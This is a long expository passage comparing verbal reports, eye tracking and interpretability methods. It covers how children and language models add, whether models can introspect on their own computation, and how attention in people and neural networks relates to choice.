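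Ericsson and Simon also pointed out a neglected detail in Maier's results. Everyone who failed to mention the hint described the solution as arriving in a single step. The hint may have led some people to the answer so quickly that they had little to remember. If they then had to infer what had helped, it is not surprising that some picked the useless hint.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. These are the things that Ericsson and Simon wanted people to report. A child who says "6, 7, 8, 9" while adding gives a sequence of intermediate values, which the min strategy predicts and counting from one does not. A child who says "I'm good at math" gives an explanation that fits any strategy. (The same distinction applies when a language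 model explains how it added two numbers.)

For similar reasons, Ericsson and Simon would give little weight to a person simply agreeing that they used subgoals to solve a problem. They would give more weight to an immediate description of particular subgoals that fits the other evidence, because that is harder to give without remembering them. Siegler's method partly meets this standard because the children described one short problem at a time. It also included an independent check on their answers.

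The model predicts that reports will be incomplete. People don't attend to the steps of a well-practiced skill, and they tend to stop talking when a task gets difficult. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol (a record of what someone says while thinking) is reliable "only for what it positively contains". They also concede that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review did not measure what people had attended to, so their own reinterpretation of those studies was partly speculation.

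### Whether thinking aloud changes performance

Even an accurate report would be misleading if talking changed how people did the task. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who worked silently with people who talked as they worked. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it. Both kinds of instruction tended to slow people down. These results fit Ericsson and Simon's distinction well.

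Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, call a report *reactive* if making it changes the process, and *nonveridical* if it leaves out thoughts or includes ones that never occurred. Comparing performance with a silent group tests only for reactivity. For example, a child who silently counts "6, 7, 8" to solve 5 + 3 and says only "eight" would perform exactly as well as in silence, but the report would leave out the strategy.

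An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects on different tasks, much as Siegler's averages hid different strategies. Russo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between thinking aloud and working silently over four tasks. But thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when people had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three three-digit numbers in their heads.

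Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for the drop in mental addition, because talking competes with holding partial sums in memory. It does not predict the improvement with gambles. Each result comes from only six people per condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain, but the results are a good reason to include a silent group in every new study. Russo and colleagues also checked the reports people gave after each task against reports made during it, and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks.

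### Thousands of transcripts

Studies of thinking aloud used to be small because researchers had to code every transcript by hand. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used AI to transcribe and code recordings of 640 people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the person mentioned. Its graphs matched those of two human coders somewhat less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other. The model took less than two hours and cost $74, whereas the humans would have needed about 816 hours.

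Another 60 people played without instructions to talk. They solved 53% of the problems, and those who thought aloud solved 49%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Thinking aloud added about 7 seconds to an average of 118. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups, so there was no sign that talking changed how people approached them.

The recordings show how incomplete such reports can be. Wurgaft and colleagues had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 trials, almost a fifth, because people had said nothing relevant, despite automatic reminders to keep talking. One of their main findings is that 47% of people who failed a problem that required division had never tried dividing, according to the graphs, but some of them may have considered it without saying so. The graphs also can't show whether people search through possible operations at all, because the coding scheme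 is based on the assumption that they do.

*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (Xie, Xiong and Wilson, 2025) applies a similar approach to 44,038 transcripts of people choosing between risky options. A language model with access to the transcripts predicted the choices better than standard psychological models and neural networks. But someone who says "I'll take the safe one" makes the choice easy to predict without revealing how they reached it, so accurate prediction doesn't establish that the transcripts describe the decision process.

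### When the reports change the model

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether reports help identify an algorithm. The data came from 72 people who thought aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that might explain the choices, tested them and tried to improve on the best one. It did this once with the choices alone and once with the transcripts as well.

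Xie and colleagues sorted the best programs into three main types. An *integrated utility* program combines each option's payoffs and probabilities into an overall value before comparing them. An *explicit comparator* calculates the difference between two values directly, and a *rule-based* program applies conditions such as "if the loss is large, avoid it". Adding the transcripts changed the type for 69.4% of people, most often from an explicit comparator to integrated utility.

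That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the type would change if the search ran again on the same data. If each search picked one of three equally common types at random, two searches would disagree 67% of the time. The real searches were surely not that random, but Xie and colleagues don't report how often repeated searches disagreed. They could calculate this from the programs they set aside, because they ran every search ten times and kept only the best program.

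The new programs predicted better on average, which is some evidence in their favor. They did better for 59.7% of people on ten choices that the language model had not seen in its instructions. However, the search used those same ten choices to decide which programs to keep and improve, so the choices were not a fully independent test.

There is also a problem of mimicry. Suppose one program calculates the values U(A) and U(B) separately, while another calculates their difference. A common rule for turning values into choices gives the same probability in both cases:

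P(choose A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

If the two programs value the options in the same way, no set of choices can tell them apart. So if one program fits the choices better, the difference must come from how it values the options rather than from its type.

Before concluding that the new type is the true one, researchers would have to show that repeated searches give the same type for the same person, and that swapping in another person's transcripts removes the benefit. They could also teach people to use a particular method and check that the search identifies it.

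They would then need new gambles on which the old and new programs disagree. Suppose in each of ten gambles, the new program gives one option a 70% chance of being chosen, and the old program gives it 30%. If the person picks that option eight times, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.3 / 0.7)², or about 161 in favor of the new program. This would support the new type only if the best programs of the other types, refitted to the earlier choices, also predicted the new choices badly. If the types predict the same choices, researchers would need evidence about the steps themselves, perhaps from eye movements, and the types would have to predict different patterns in that evidence.

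## Addition in language models

Researchers have far more direct evidence about how language models add than psychologists had about how children add, yet they have proposed four different accounts. These describe addition as combining waves, rotating around a helix, applying a large collection of narrow rules, or computing the answer's rough size and its last digit along separate paths.

In most of these studies, the model takes in a number such as 36 as one token and produces the answer as one token, so it cannot output partial results first. Besides attention, each layer contains an *MLP*, a group of neurons that processes each token separately.

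### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. Single neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable thing. They drew a graph of the features that contributed to the answer and labeled each feature by checking which of 10,000 sums activated it.

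In the graph, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On a separate path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

No step carries the 1, and none has to, because an estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5 is enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105.

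The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorized addition table. A simple neuron can't detect a particular sum of two digits, a and b, directly. Suppose the neuron's input is a value that depends on a plus a value that depends on b, and the neuron is active when this input is positive. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two problems have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them is also positive. The neuron therefore can't respond only to sums of 5, and the network needs an intermediate step.

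The graph describes the imitation network, so the team tested it by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations, where Claude has to predict the year from a journal's volume number. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, replacing that feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

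This shows that the last digit depends on the pair feature, but it doesn't rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would swap in the feature for 1 and 4, which also gives a 5 but carries nothing. For 36 + 59, a model that carried would then answer 85, while a model with two separate paths would still answer 95. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in which they suppressed the features for the last digits. The features for the rough size hardly changed, though they should have if the rough size depended on a carry.

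These tests cover only a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it doesn't explain how Claude works out which numbers to add.

### Waves

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar division of labor in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. The researchers trained the model further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of new sums right, and then measured how much each layer raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

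Fourier analysis breaks such a pattern of scores into waves. A wave's *period* is the distance between its peaks, and the strongest short waves in GPT-2 XL had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 36 + 59, a wave with period 2 would raise the scores of odd numbers, and one with period 10 would raise the scores of numbers ending in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105. A very long wave would raise the scores of numbers near 95, so only 95 would get a large boost from all three waves.

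Zhou and colleagues then removed the long or short waves from different parts of the model:

| Waves removed | Accuracy if removed from attention | Accuracy if removed from MLPs | Accuracy if removed from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The kinds of error are more informative than the drops in accuracy. Removing long waves from the MLPs caused the model to miss by 10, 50 or 100, though it still got the last digit right. When short waves were removed from attention instead, its answers were roughly the right size but off by up to 5.

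This is good evidence that the two kinds of wave have different functions, but weaker evidence that attention does most of the computation for the last digit. Attention also has to bring the two numbers together, so removing its short waves may have destroyed some of the information about their last digits before any part of the model had added the numbers.

A network can learn to add without developing the short waves. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums from random starting weights, it didn't develop them, reached only 94.44% accuracy and often made off-by-one errors. A smaller version of GPT-2 got 53.95% of sums right when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a model trained on ordinary text.

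### A helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without giving them extra training in arithmetic. On sums of numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the models' representation of a number as a generalized helix. It combines a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the models add with the Clock algorithm from modular addition, which adds the two angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

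| Period of circle | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum of angles | What this implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

In principle, the largest circle is nearly enough to determine the answer, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. The smaller circles make these numbers easier to distinguish.

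There is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for its inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the state at the first number's token in one sum and patched it into a sum with a different first number, which raised the score of the answer to the original sum by up to 8.34. Patching in a fitted helix with nine components raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from the helix being able to fit anything.

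Kantamneni and Tegmark know less about the addition itself. In GPT-J, attention moves the helices for a and b to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The model could still answer 80% of the prompts with all but about 1% of its neurons ablated. Replacing the remaining neurons' inputs with values calculated from the helices preserved about 75% of that performance. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the multiplication of sines and cosines that the Clock algorithm requires.

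"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" shows that the models represent each input number as a helix, and the sum as a helix too. The paper treats the helix for the sum as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. That inference is risky, because any method that leaves the sum in the model's usual number format would produce the same helix. The Pizza could do this, and so could a memorized table of digit pairs. The paper acknowledges that the Clock may be one method among several, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect on the answer.

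GPT-J's mistakes are easier to explain with circles than with carrying. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. A missed carry makes an answer 10 too small, but only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and such sums were not significantly more common among these errors. Numbers that differ by 10, such as 85, 95 and 105, lie at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the largest circle can separate them.

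Zhou and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, and suggested that these models use waves too. The error pattern is weak evidence on its own, because missed carries could also produce it.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models. But they concluded that each model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that different neurons apply, rather than with a single procedure.

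They first used activation patching to find the circuit that does arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for good performance.

Next, they looked at when each of these neurons was active. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, certain digit patterns or two identical numbers. On 36 + 59, one neuron might raise the scores of numbers between 90 and 100, another those of multiples of 5, and a third those of odd numbers. Each adds a little to the score of 95, and together they make it the highest.

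The 96% figure shows where the arithmetic happens, but a circuit that used the Clock algorithm could preserve the score just as well. Nikankin and colleagues also matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule. This is hard to interpret because they chose the types of rule after looking at the neurons and required only a 60% overlap between the sums that activated a neuron and the sums the rule covered.

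Ablation gave them a better test. Removing all the neurons for one rule at a time lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on sums where the rule applied, and usually by less on other sums. Removing neurons for the rules that applied to a particular sum also lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. The rules therefore predict which neurons matter for which sums, although a neuron that was part of a wave would also matter more for some sums than others.

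The rules are less helpful for explaining mistakes. On average, sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than sums it got right. The matching neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support in the sums it got wrong, but this doesn't explain why the support was weaker.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The accounts agree about much of the information that the models use to get 95:

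| Account | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths | A feature for sums near 92 | A feature for 6 and 9, then one for sums ending in 5 |
| Waves | Long waves that are high around 95 | Short waves that peak at numbers ending in 5 |
| Helix | The line and the circle with period 100 | The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Heuristics | Neurons for ranges, such as 90 to 100 | Neurons for remainders, such as multiples of 5 |

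A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 would be consistent with any of these accounts. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, since two of the teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected the neurons to the waves in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer, that the model uses both for ordinary sums and questions like "what month is six months after August?" The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a single period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A single neuron can therefore look like a rule about remainders even though it belongs to a cluster that represents a position on a circle.

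The questions about months are also an unusually clear case of a decodable representation that suggests the wrong algorithm. Llama represents the months as a circle with 12 positions, but it does not answer these questions by counting around that circle. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying part of the model's state from a months question into an ordinary sum. If the model had counted around the circle, the copied state could not have distinguished 9 from 21, because both stand for September, but the patched model gave different numbers for the two.

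Asked for the month six months after August, the patched model tended to answer 14. This suggests that Llama first adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way and then converts 14 into February. Across all the questions about months, the patched model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never with a month.

Even in Llama, it is still unclear how sharply the neurons respond. A neuron that follows a pure wave with period 10 and peaks at sums ending in 5 should respond about 81% as strongly to sums ending in 4 or 6, since cos 36° is about 0.81. A neuron that follows a strict rule about sums ending in 5 should not respond to those sums at all. Real neurons could fall anywhere in between, and then both descriptions would be approximations.

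Some newer evidence doesn't distinguish between the accounts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama 3 models use a common set of neurons for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one fixed more than 97% of such mistakes in addition and subtraction. This supports a shared circuit, but the neurons are in the layers where the answer becomes decodable, so copying their activations may have just transferred the finished answer.

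Other models may add differently. A model that writes its answer one digit at a time, starting from the left, has to account for a carry before it writes the digits to the right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers this way. They decoded a continuous estimate of how much the columns on the right contribute to the next digit.

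For 36 + 59, the last digits add up to 15, so the estimate for the tens column would be 1.5. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If the true value is just below 2, a little noise can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit too large by one. Wen and colleagues report that this rounding model predicts the pattern of Qwen's errors. They could also use the decoded values to correct some mistakes, which shows that the information is present but not that Qwen uses it to choose the digit.

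This is much closer to carrying than the two paths in Claude are. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem, and there may be no single algorithm to find.

### What averages can hide

Most of the percentages above are averages over many sums, so they could hide a mixture of methods, as average reaction times hid the different strategies of Siegler's children. For example, the fitted helices preserve 75% of the performance of GPT-J's neurons. The failures might be scattered at random, or they might be a particular kind of sum that the model solves another way. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't rule out the second possibility, since they allow that the Clock could be part of an ensemble.

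In a bag of heuristics, several heuristics contribute to each sum, and the mixture may also change from sum to sum. For example, neurons that respond to identical numbers can help with 36 + 36 but not with 36 + 59. Researchers could check for such differences by reporting results separately for sums with and without a carry, or for round numbers. Siegler had to sort trials by children's reports, but these researchers could also use the computation itself and group sums by which neurons matter most.

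Tracing one prompt at a time, as Anthropic did, avoids the averaging problem but doesn't show how common a method is. The patching experiments on GPT-J used only sums that the model answered correctly, so they provide little evidence about the fifth of sums that it gets wrong.

### Claude's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the answer to 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The team traced how Claude had produced 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before, so Claude had not switched to the textbook method for this prompt.

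The explanation is partly right, because Claude does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carry. A carry could be missing because the graph is incomplete, but the paths the team found can produce 95 without one.

Claude had answered in a single step, so it had no written intermediate results to describe. The question also asked for an explanation after the fact, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least in people. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain sums by imitating explanations in their training data, and learn to add by a different process. If so, Claude would probably have mentioned carrying no matter how it had added, and its report would be almost useless for choosing between accounts of how it added.

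One wrong explanation doesn't show that models can never report accurately on their own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that models can misdescribe how they calculate, but presents experiments in which they sometimes reported other internal states correctly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires more than accuracy for a report to count as introspection. The report must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not simply infer that state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as something to report, instead of translating it directly into words.

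A model's explanation of how it adds can be correct by accident, so it matters whether the explanation causally depends on the computation. Because its training data included Anthropic's study, a later model might generate the explanation that it estimates the size of the sum and looks up the last digit. This explanation could be true, but it would stay the same if researchers changed how the model added.

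*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that rules out some of these shortcuts. Researchers trained models to make choices using random weights for different attributes, then asked them in a separate conversation how much weight they gave to each. The reported and actual weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50, which rose to 0.74 and 0.75 after training on accurate reports. The models couldn't have guessed the random weights from what people usually prefer, but they might have learned facts about their own preferences during training, without observing how they made each choice.

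Results on simpler questions are mixed too. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's stated judgments about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to act on their trained preferences long before they could describe them accurately, which fits the suggestion that doing and explaining are separate skills. The paper also tests whether the same internal components drive both the behavior and the report. Researchers could run a similar test for addition by checking whether changing the feature for 6 and 9 affects Claude's explanation as well as its answer.

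## Eye movements and choices between gambles

People can be wrong about how they reached a decision, but they usually have to look at information before they use it. Psychologists therefore record what people look at, in what order and for how long. This is a form of *process tracing*, a term that also covers thinking aloud. *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) describes the two main tools. Eye trackers measure where a person is looking, often more than 1,000 times a second. Mouselab hides each piece of information in a box on a computer screen and records which boxes the person opens with the mouse.

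Choices between gambles are a good test of these tools, because theories that assume very different steps often predict the same choice.

### One attribute at a time

Most theories of choices between gambles assume that people weight each outcome by its probability. In the simplest version, a gamble is worth its *expected value*, so an 80% chance of winning 4,000 is worth 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200. Expected utility theory replaces the amounts with subjective values. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992, also replaces the probabilities with subjective weights, but a gamble's worth is still the sum of each value multiplied by its weight.

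Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people make difficult choices without multiplying anything. For two gambles with two possible gains each, their heuristic has up to three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
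3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose the choice is between an 80% chance of 4,000 (otherwise nothing) and 3,000 for certain. The minimum gains are 0 and 3,000, so they differ by 3,000. A tenth of the largest gain is 400, which the heuristic rounds to 500 because people tend to think in round numbers. Since 3,000 is more than 500, the heuristic picks the certain 3,000 without using the probabilities. When Kahneman and Tversky offered people this choice, 80% of them also picked the certain 3,000.

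Dividing both chances of winning by four gives a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Both gambles have a minimum gain of 0, and the probabilities of getting it, 80% and 75%, are too close for the heuristic to base the choice on them. It therefore picks the gamble with the larger prize, as 65% of people did. Expected utility theory can't explain both majority choices, because dividing both probabilities by four doesn't change which gamble has the higher expected utility.

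Prospect theory can explain both choices. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameter values, an 80% chance counts as about 61%, and the first gamble is worth 0.78 times as much as the certain 3,000. In the second pair, the gamble with the larger prize is worth 1.16 times as much as the other. The heuristic predicts the same two choices, so they can't distinguish it from prospect theory. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice*, warned that this problem is common in tests of the heuristic, because the gamble it picks is often the one that the rest of the information also favors.

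Better-chosen gambles can distinguish between the theories. If the 80% chance in the first pair rises to 99%, the heuristic still picks the certain 3,000, but prospect theory now favors the gamble. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler found that people's preferences respond to information the heuristic ignores. The heuristic's proponents acknowledge this in a later paper, *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013).

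Other choices support the heuristic. In one set of five gambles, most people preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but also E to A. The heuristic predicts this cycle because it ignores small differences in probability between neighboring gambles, but not the larger difference between A and E. A theory that gives each gamble a fixed value can't produce a cycle.

### Where people should look

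The theories also predict different orders of looking. Someone who weighs outcomes needs each amount together with its probability, so they should mostly look back and forth within one gamble. Someone who uses the heuristic should look from one gamble's minimum gain to the other's, and go on to the probabilities only if the minimums are too close.

In practice the predictions overlap, because people have to read the problem before they can apply either method. In *Postscript*, a 2008 reply to critics, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig assume that everyone starts by reading all eight numbers, one gamble at a time. This takes seven eye movements, only one of them between gambles. Weighing then repeats these seven moves. The heuristic adds one to five moves, depending on which step settles the choice, and most of these are between gambles.

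Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) criticized the heuristic in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*. They broke it down into elementary steps, such as reading a number, and used Mouselab to test what these steps implied. For example, people should open the boxes with minimum gains more often than those with maximum gains, and keep them open longer. Of 28 tests, 11 matched the heuristic's predictions, 3 went the opposite way and 14 found no significant difference. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the heuristic explains some of the variation in attention to outcomes, but not why people move so often between an outcome and its probability.

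The tests favored the heuristic 11 to 3, but the three that went against it included the test of moves between outcomes and probabilities, which both sides agreed was more important than the others.

Glöckner and Herbold (2011), in *An eye-tracking study on information processing in risky decisions*, recorded people's eye movements during 40 choices between two-outcome gambles. The heuristic conflicted with people's choices, their decision times, how much information they looked at, how long each look lasted and the direction of their search. Prospect theory predicted the choices well, but the eye movements did not suggest that people were deliberately calculating weighted sums.

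Glöckner and Herbold therefore favored theories in which people combine the numbers partly automatically. In one such theory, *decision field theory*, attention shifts between possible outcomes, and a preference builds up until one gamble is far enough ahead. Theories like this are harder to test with eye movements because an automatic process might combine the numbers after people look at them in almost any order, whereas a deliberate calculation has to take them in some order.

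### The defenders' reply

Brandstätter and colleagues objected to how their critics had interpreted the moves. The critics had divided the number of moves between an outcome and its probability by the number of moves between gambles on the same attribute, and had taken a ratio above 1 as evidence for weighing. But someone who only weighs should have a ratio of 4, and someone who only compares attributes should have a ratio of 0.5. If half the people in a study did each, the average ratio would be 2.25. Brandstätter and colleagues argued that lower averages are consistent with most people comparing attributes.

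They were right that 1 is not a neutral benchmark, but 2.25 depends on how researchers take the average. Someone who weighs makes four moves of the first kind for every one of the second, and someone who compares attributes makes two for every four. Averaging their ratios, 4 and 0.5, gives 2.25, but adding up both people's moves before dividing gives (4 + 2) / (1 + 4) = 1.2.

Pachur and colleagues later compared the theories' predictions directly. Forty students made 24 choices in Mouselab between gambles with similar expected values. The heuristic's predictions depend on whether it needs one, two or three steps, so the table gives three figures where the predictions differ.

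| Type of move (% of all moves) | Heuristic | Weighing | Random looking | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its probability | 50, 50, 42 | 57 | 14 | 36, 38, 35 |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25, 20, 25 | 29 | 29 | 19, 19, 17 |
| Same attribute of the other gamble | 25, 30, 33 | 14 | 14 | 24, 23, 26 |

All nine observed percentages are closer to the heuristic's predictions than to those of weighing. However, about a fifth of the students' moves were to a different attribute of the other gamble, which neither theory predicts. These moves lower every percentage for the students, which favors the heuristic in the first two rows because its predictions there are lower. The last row is better evidence because students compared the same attribute across gambles much more often than weighing predicts, despite these moves.

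The heuristic's stopping rule predicted the students' behavior less well. Under the heuristic, students would open more boxes when the choice needed more steps, but they opened an average of 13.2 for one-step choices and 11.9 for three-step choices. In one-step choices, they would also look at the minimum outcomes twice as often as the maximum ones, but they looked at them about equally often. The students evidently made some comparisons between attributes, but there is little sign that they followed this heuristic.

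In a second experiment, people's behavior was closer to the heuristic when the gambles had similar expected values, and closer to weighing when one gamble was clearly better. Pachur and colleagues suggest that people have several strategies and choose between them, much as the children Siegler studied did when adding.

### Looking at a number and using it

In the same experiments, how often people looked at an attribute had little, if anything, to do with how much weight they gave it. How often they looked depended mainly on how similar the two gambles were.

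Eye movements show what information people take in, but not what they do with it. Someone who looks at 4,000 and then at 80% may be multiplying them, checking whether the prize is likely enough to bother with, or just reading the next number. A person who remembers the 80% can also use it later without looking at it again. (A network can likewise encode information that it may not use, which is the main issue in the Othello case.)

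Researchers can learn more from eye movements by building them into models that must also predict the choice and how long it takes. *The formation of preference in risky choice* (2019) did this for pairs of simple gambles. Models that multiplied amounts by probabilities within each gamble predicted people's choices and decision times better than models that compared the gambles one attribute at a time.

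### Does looking at an option make people choose it?

Stewart, Hermens and Matthews (2015), in *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*, found that people tend to choose the gamble they look at more, mostly regardless of the numbers in it. Fiedler and Glöckner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, found that about two thirds of the way through a decision, attention shifts toward the gamble the person ends up choosing. Looking at a gamble might make people prefer it, or they might look at it because they already prefer it.

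To find out, researchers have to control where people look. In *Gaze Bias Both Reflects and Influences Preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people two faces that alternated between the sides of a screen, one for 900 ms at a time and the other for 300 ms. After several alternations, people preferred the face they had looked at longer about 59% of the time. This bias disappeared when both faces appeared in the center and people didn't have to move their eyes.

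Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008), in *Biasing Simple Choices by Manipulating Relative Visual Attention*, found a similar effect for foods that people liked. With foods they disliked, looking longer made people *less* likely to choose them. So looking doesn't simply make things more attractive. A model called the *attentional drift-diffusion model* explains both results. It assumes that evidence for option A over option B builds up at these rates:

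while looking at A: V(A) − θV(B)

while looking at B: θV(A) − V(B)

V is the value of an option, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of the option the person isn't looking at. If both foods have a value of 10 and θ is 0.3, the rate is +7 while looking at A and −7 while looking at B, so extra time on A favors A. If both have a value of −10, the signs reverse and extra time on A favors B.

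Some experiments that seem to manipulate gaze are less convincing. In *Biasing Moral Decisions by Exploiting the Dynamics of Eye Gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015), people looked freely at two answers to a moral question. The researchers randomly picked one answer as the target and asked for a decision once the person had looked at it long enough. People chose the target 58% of the time. But this could happen even if gaze only followed preference, because the method interrupts people when they are likely to be leaning toward the target.

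In *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, Pachur et al. (2018) directed people's attention to either gains or losses, which changed how strongly losses influenced their choices between gambles. When experimenters induced people to look up gambles one attribute at a time, people paid more attention to high prizes and took more risks. Attention can therefore influence a choice, although the late shift toward the chosen gamble may mostly reflect a preference already formed.

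### Attention weights in neural networks

Attention weights are the closest thing to gaze in a neural network. They determine how much each attention head takes from each token. Researchers used to present these weights as explanations of a network's judgments, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that received the most weight.

In 2019, Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The attention weights generally agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when that word was removed. Jain and Wallace could also often shuffle the weights, or find very different ones, without changing the output much.

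This can happen when a head collects similar values from different words. If the values from two words are both 2, the weights 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2, and reversing the weights also gives 2. If the values are 2 and −2, reversing the weights changes the result from 1.6 to −1.6. Recurrent networks tend to produce similar values because the state at each word already contains information about the words around it.

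Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained network had produced those weights. They also found that on some tasks, networks did about as well with equal weights for every word. Those tasks hardly required attention, so they were a poor test of whether it explains anything. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to use different weights, the results varied by task. The original weights were also more useful than the alternatives to a simpler model that processed each word separately, which suggests that they contained information about which words mattered.

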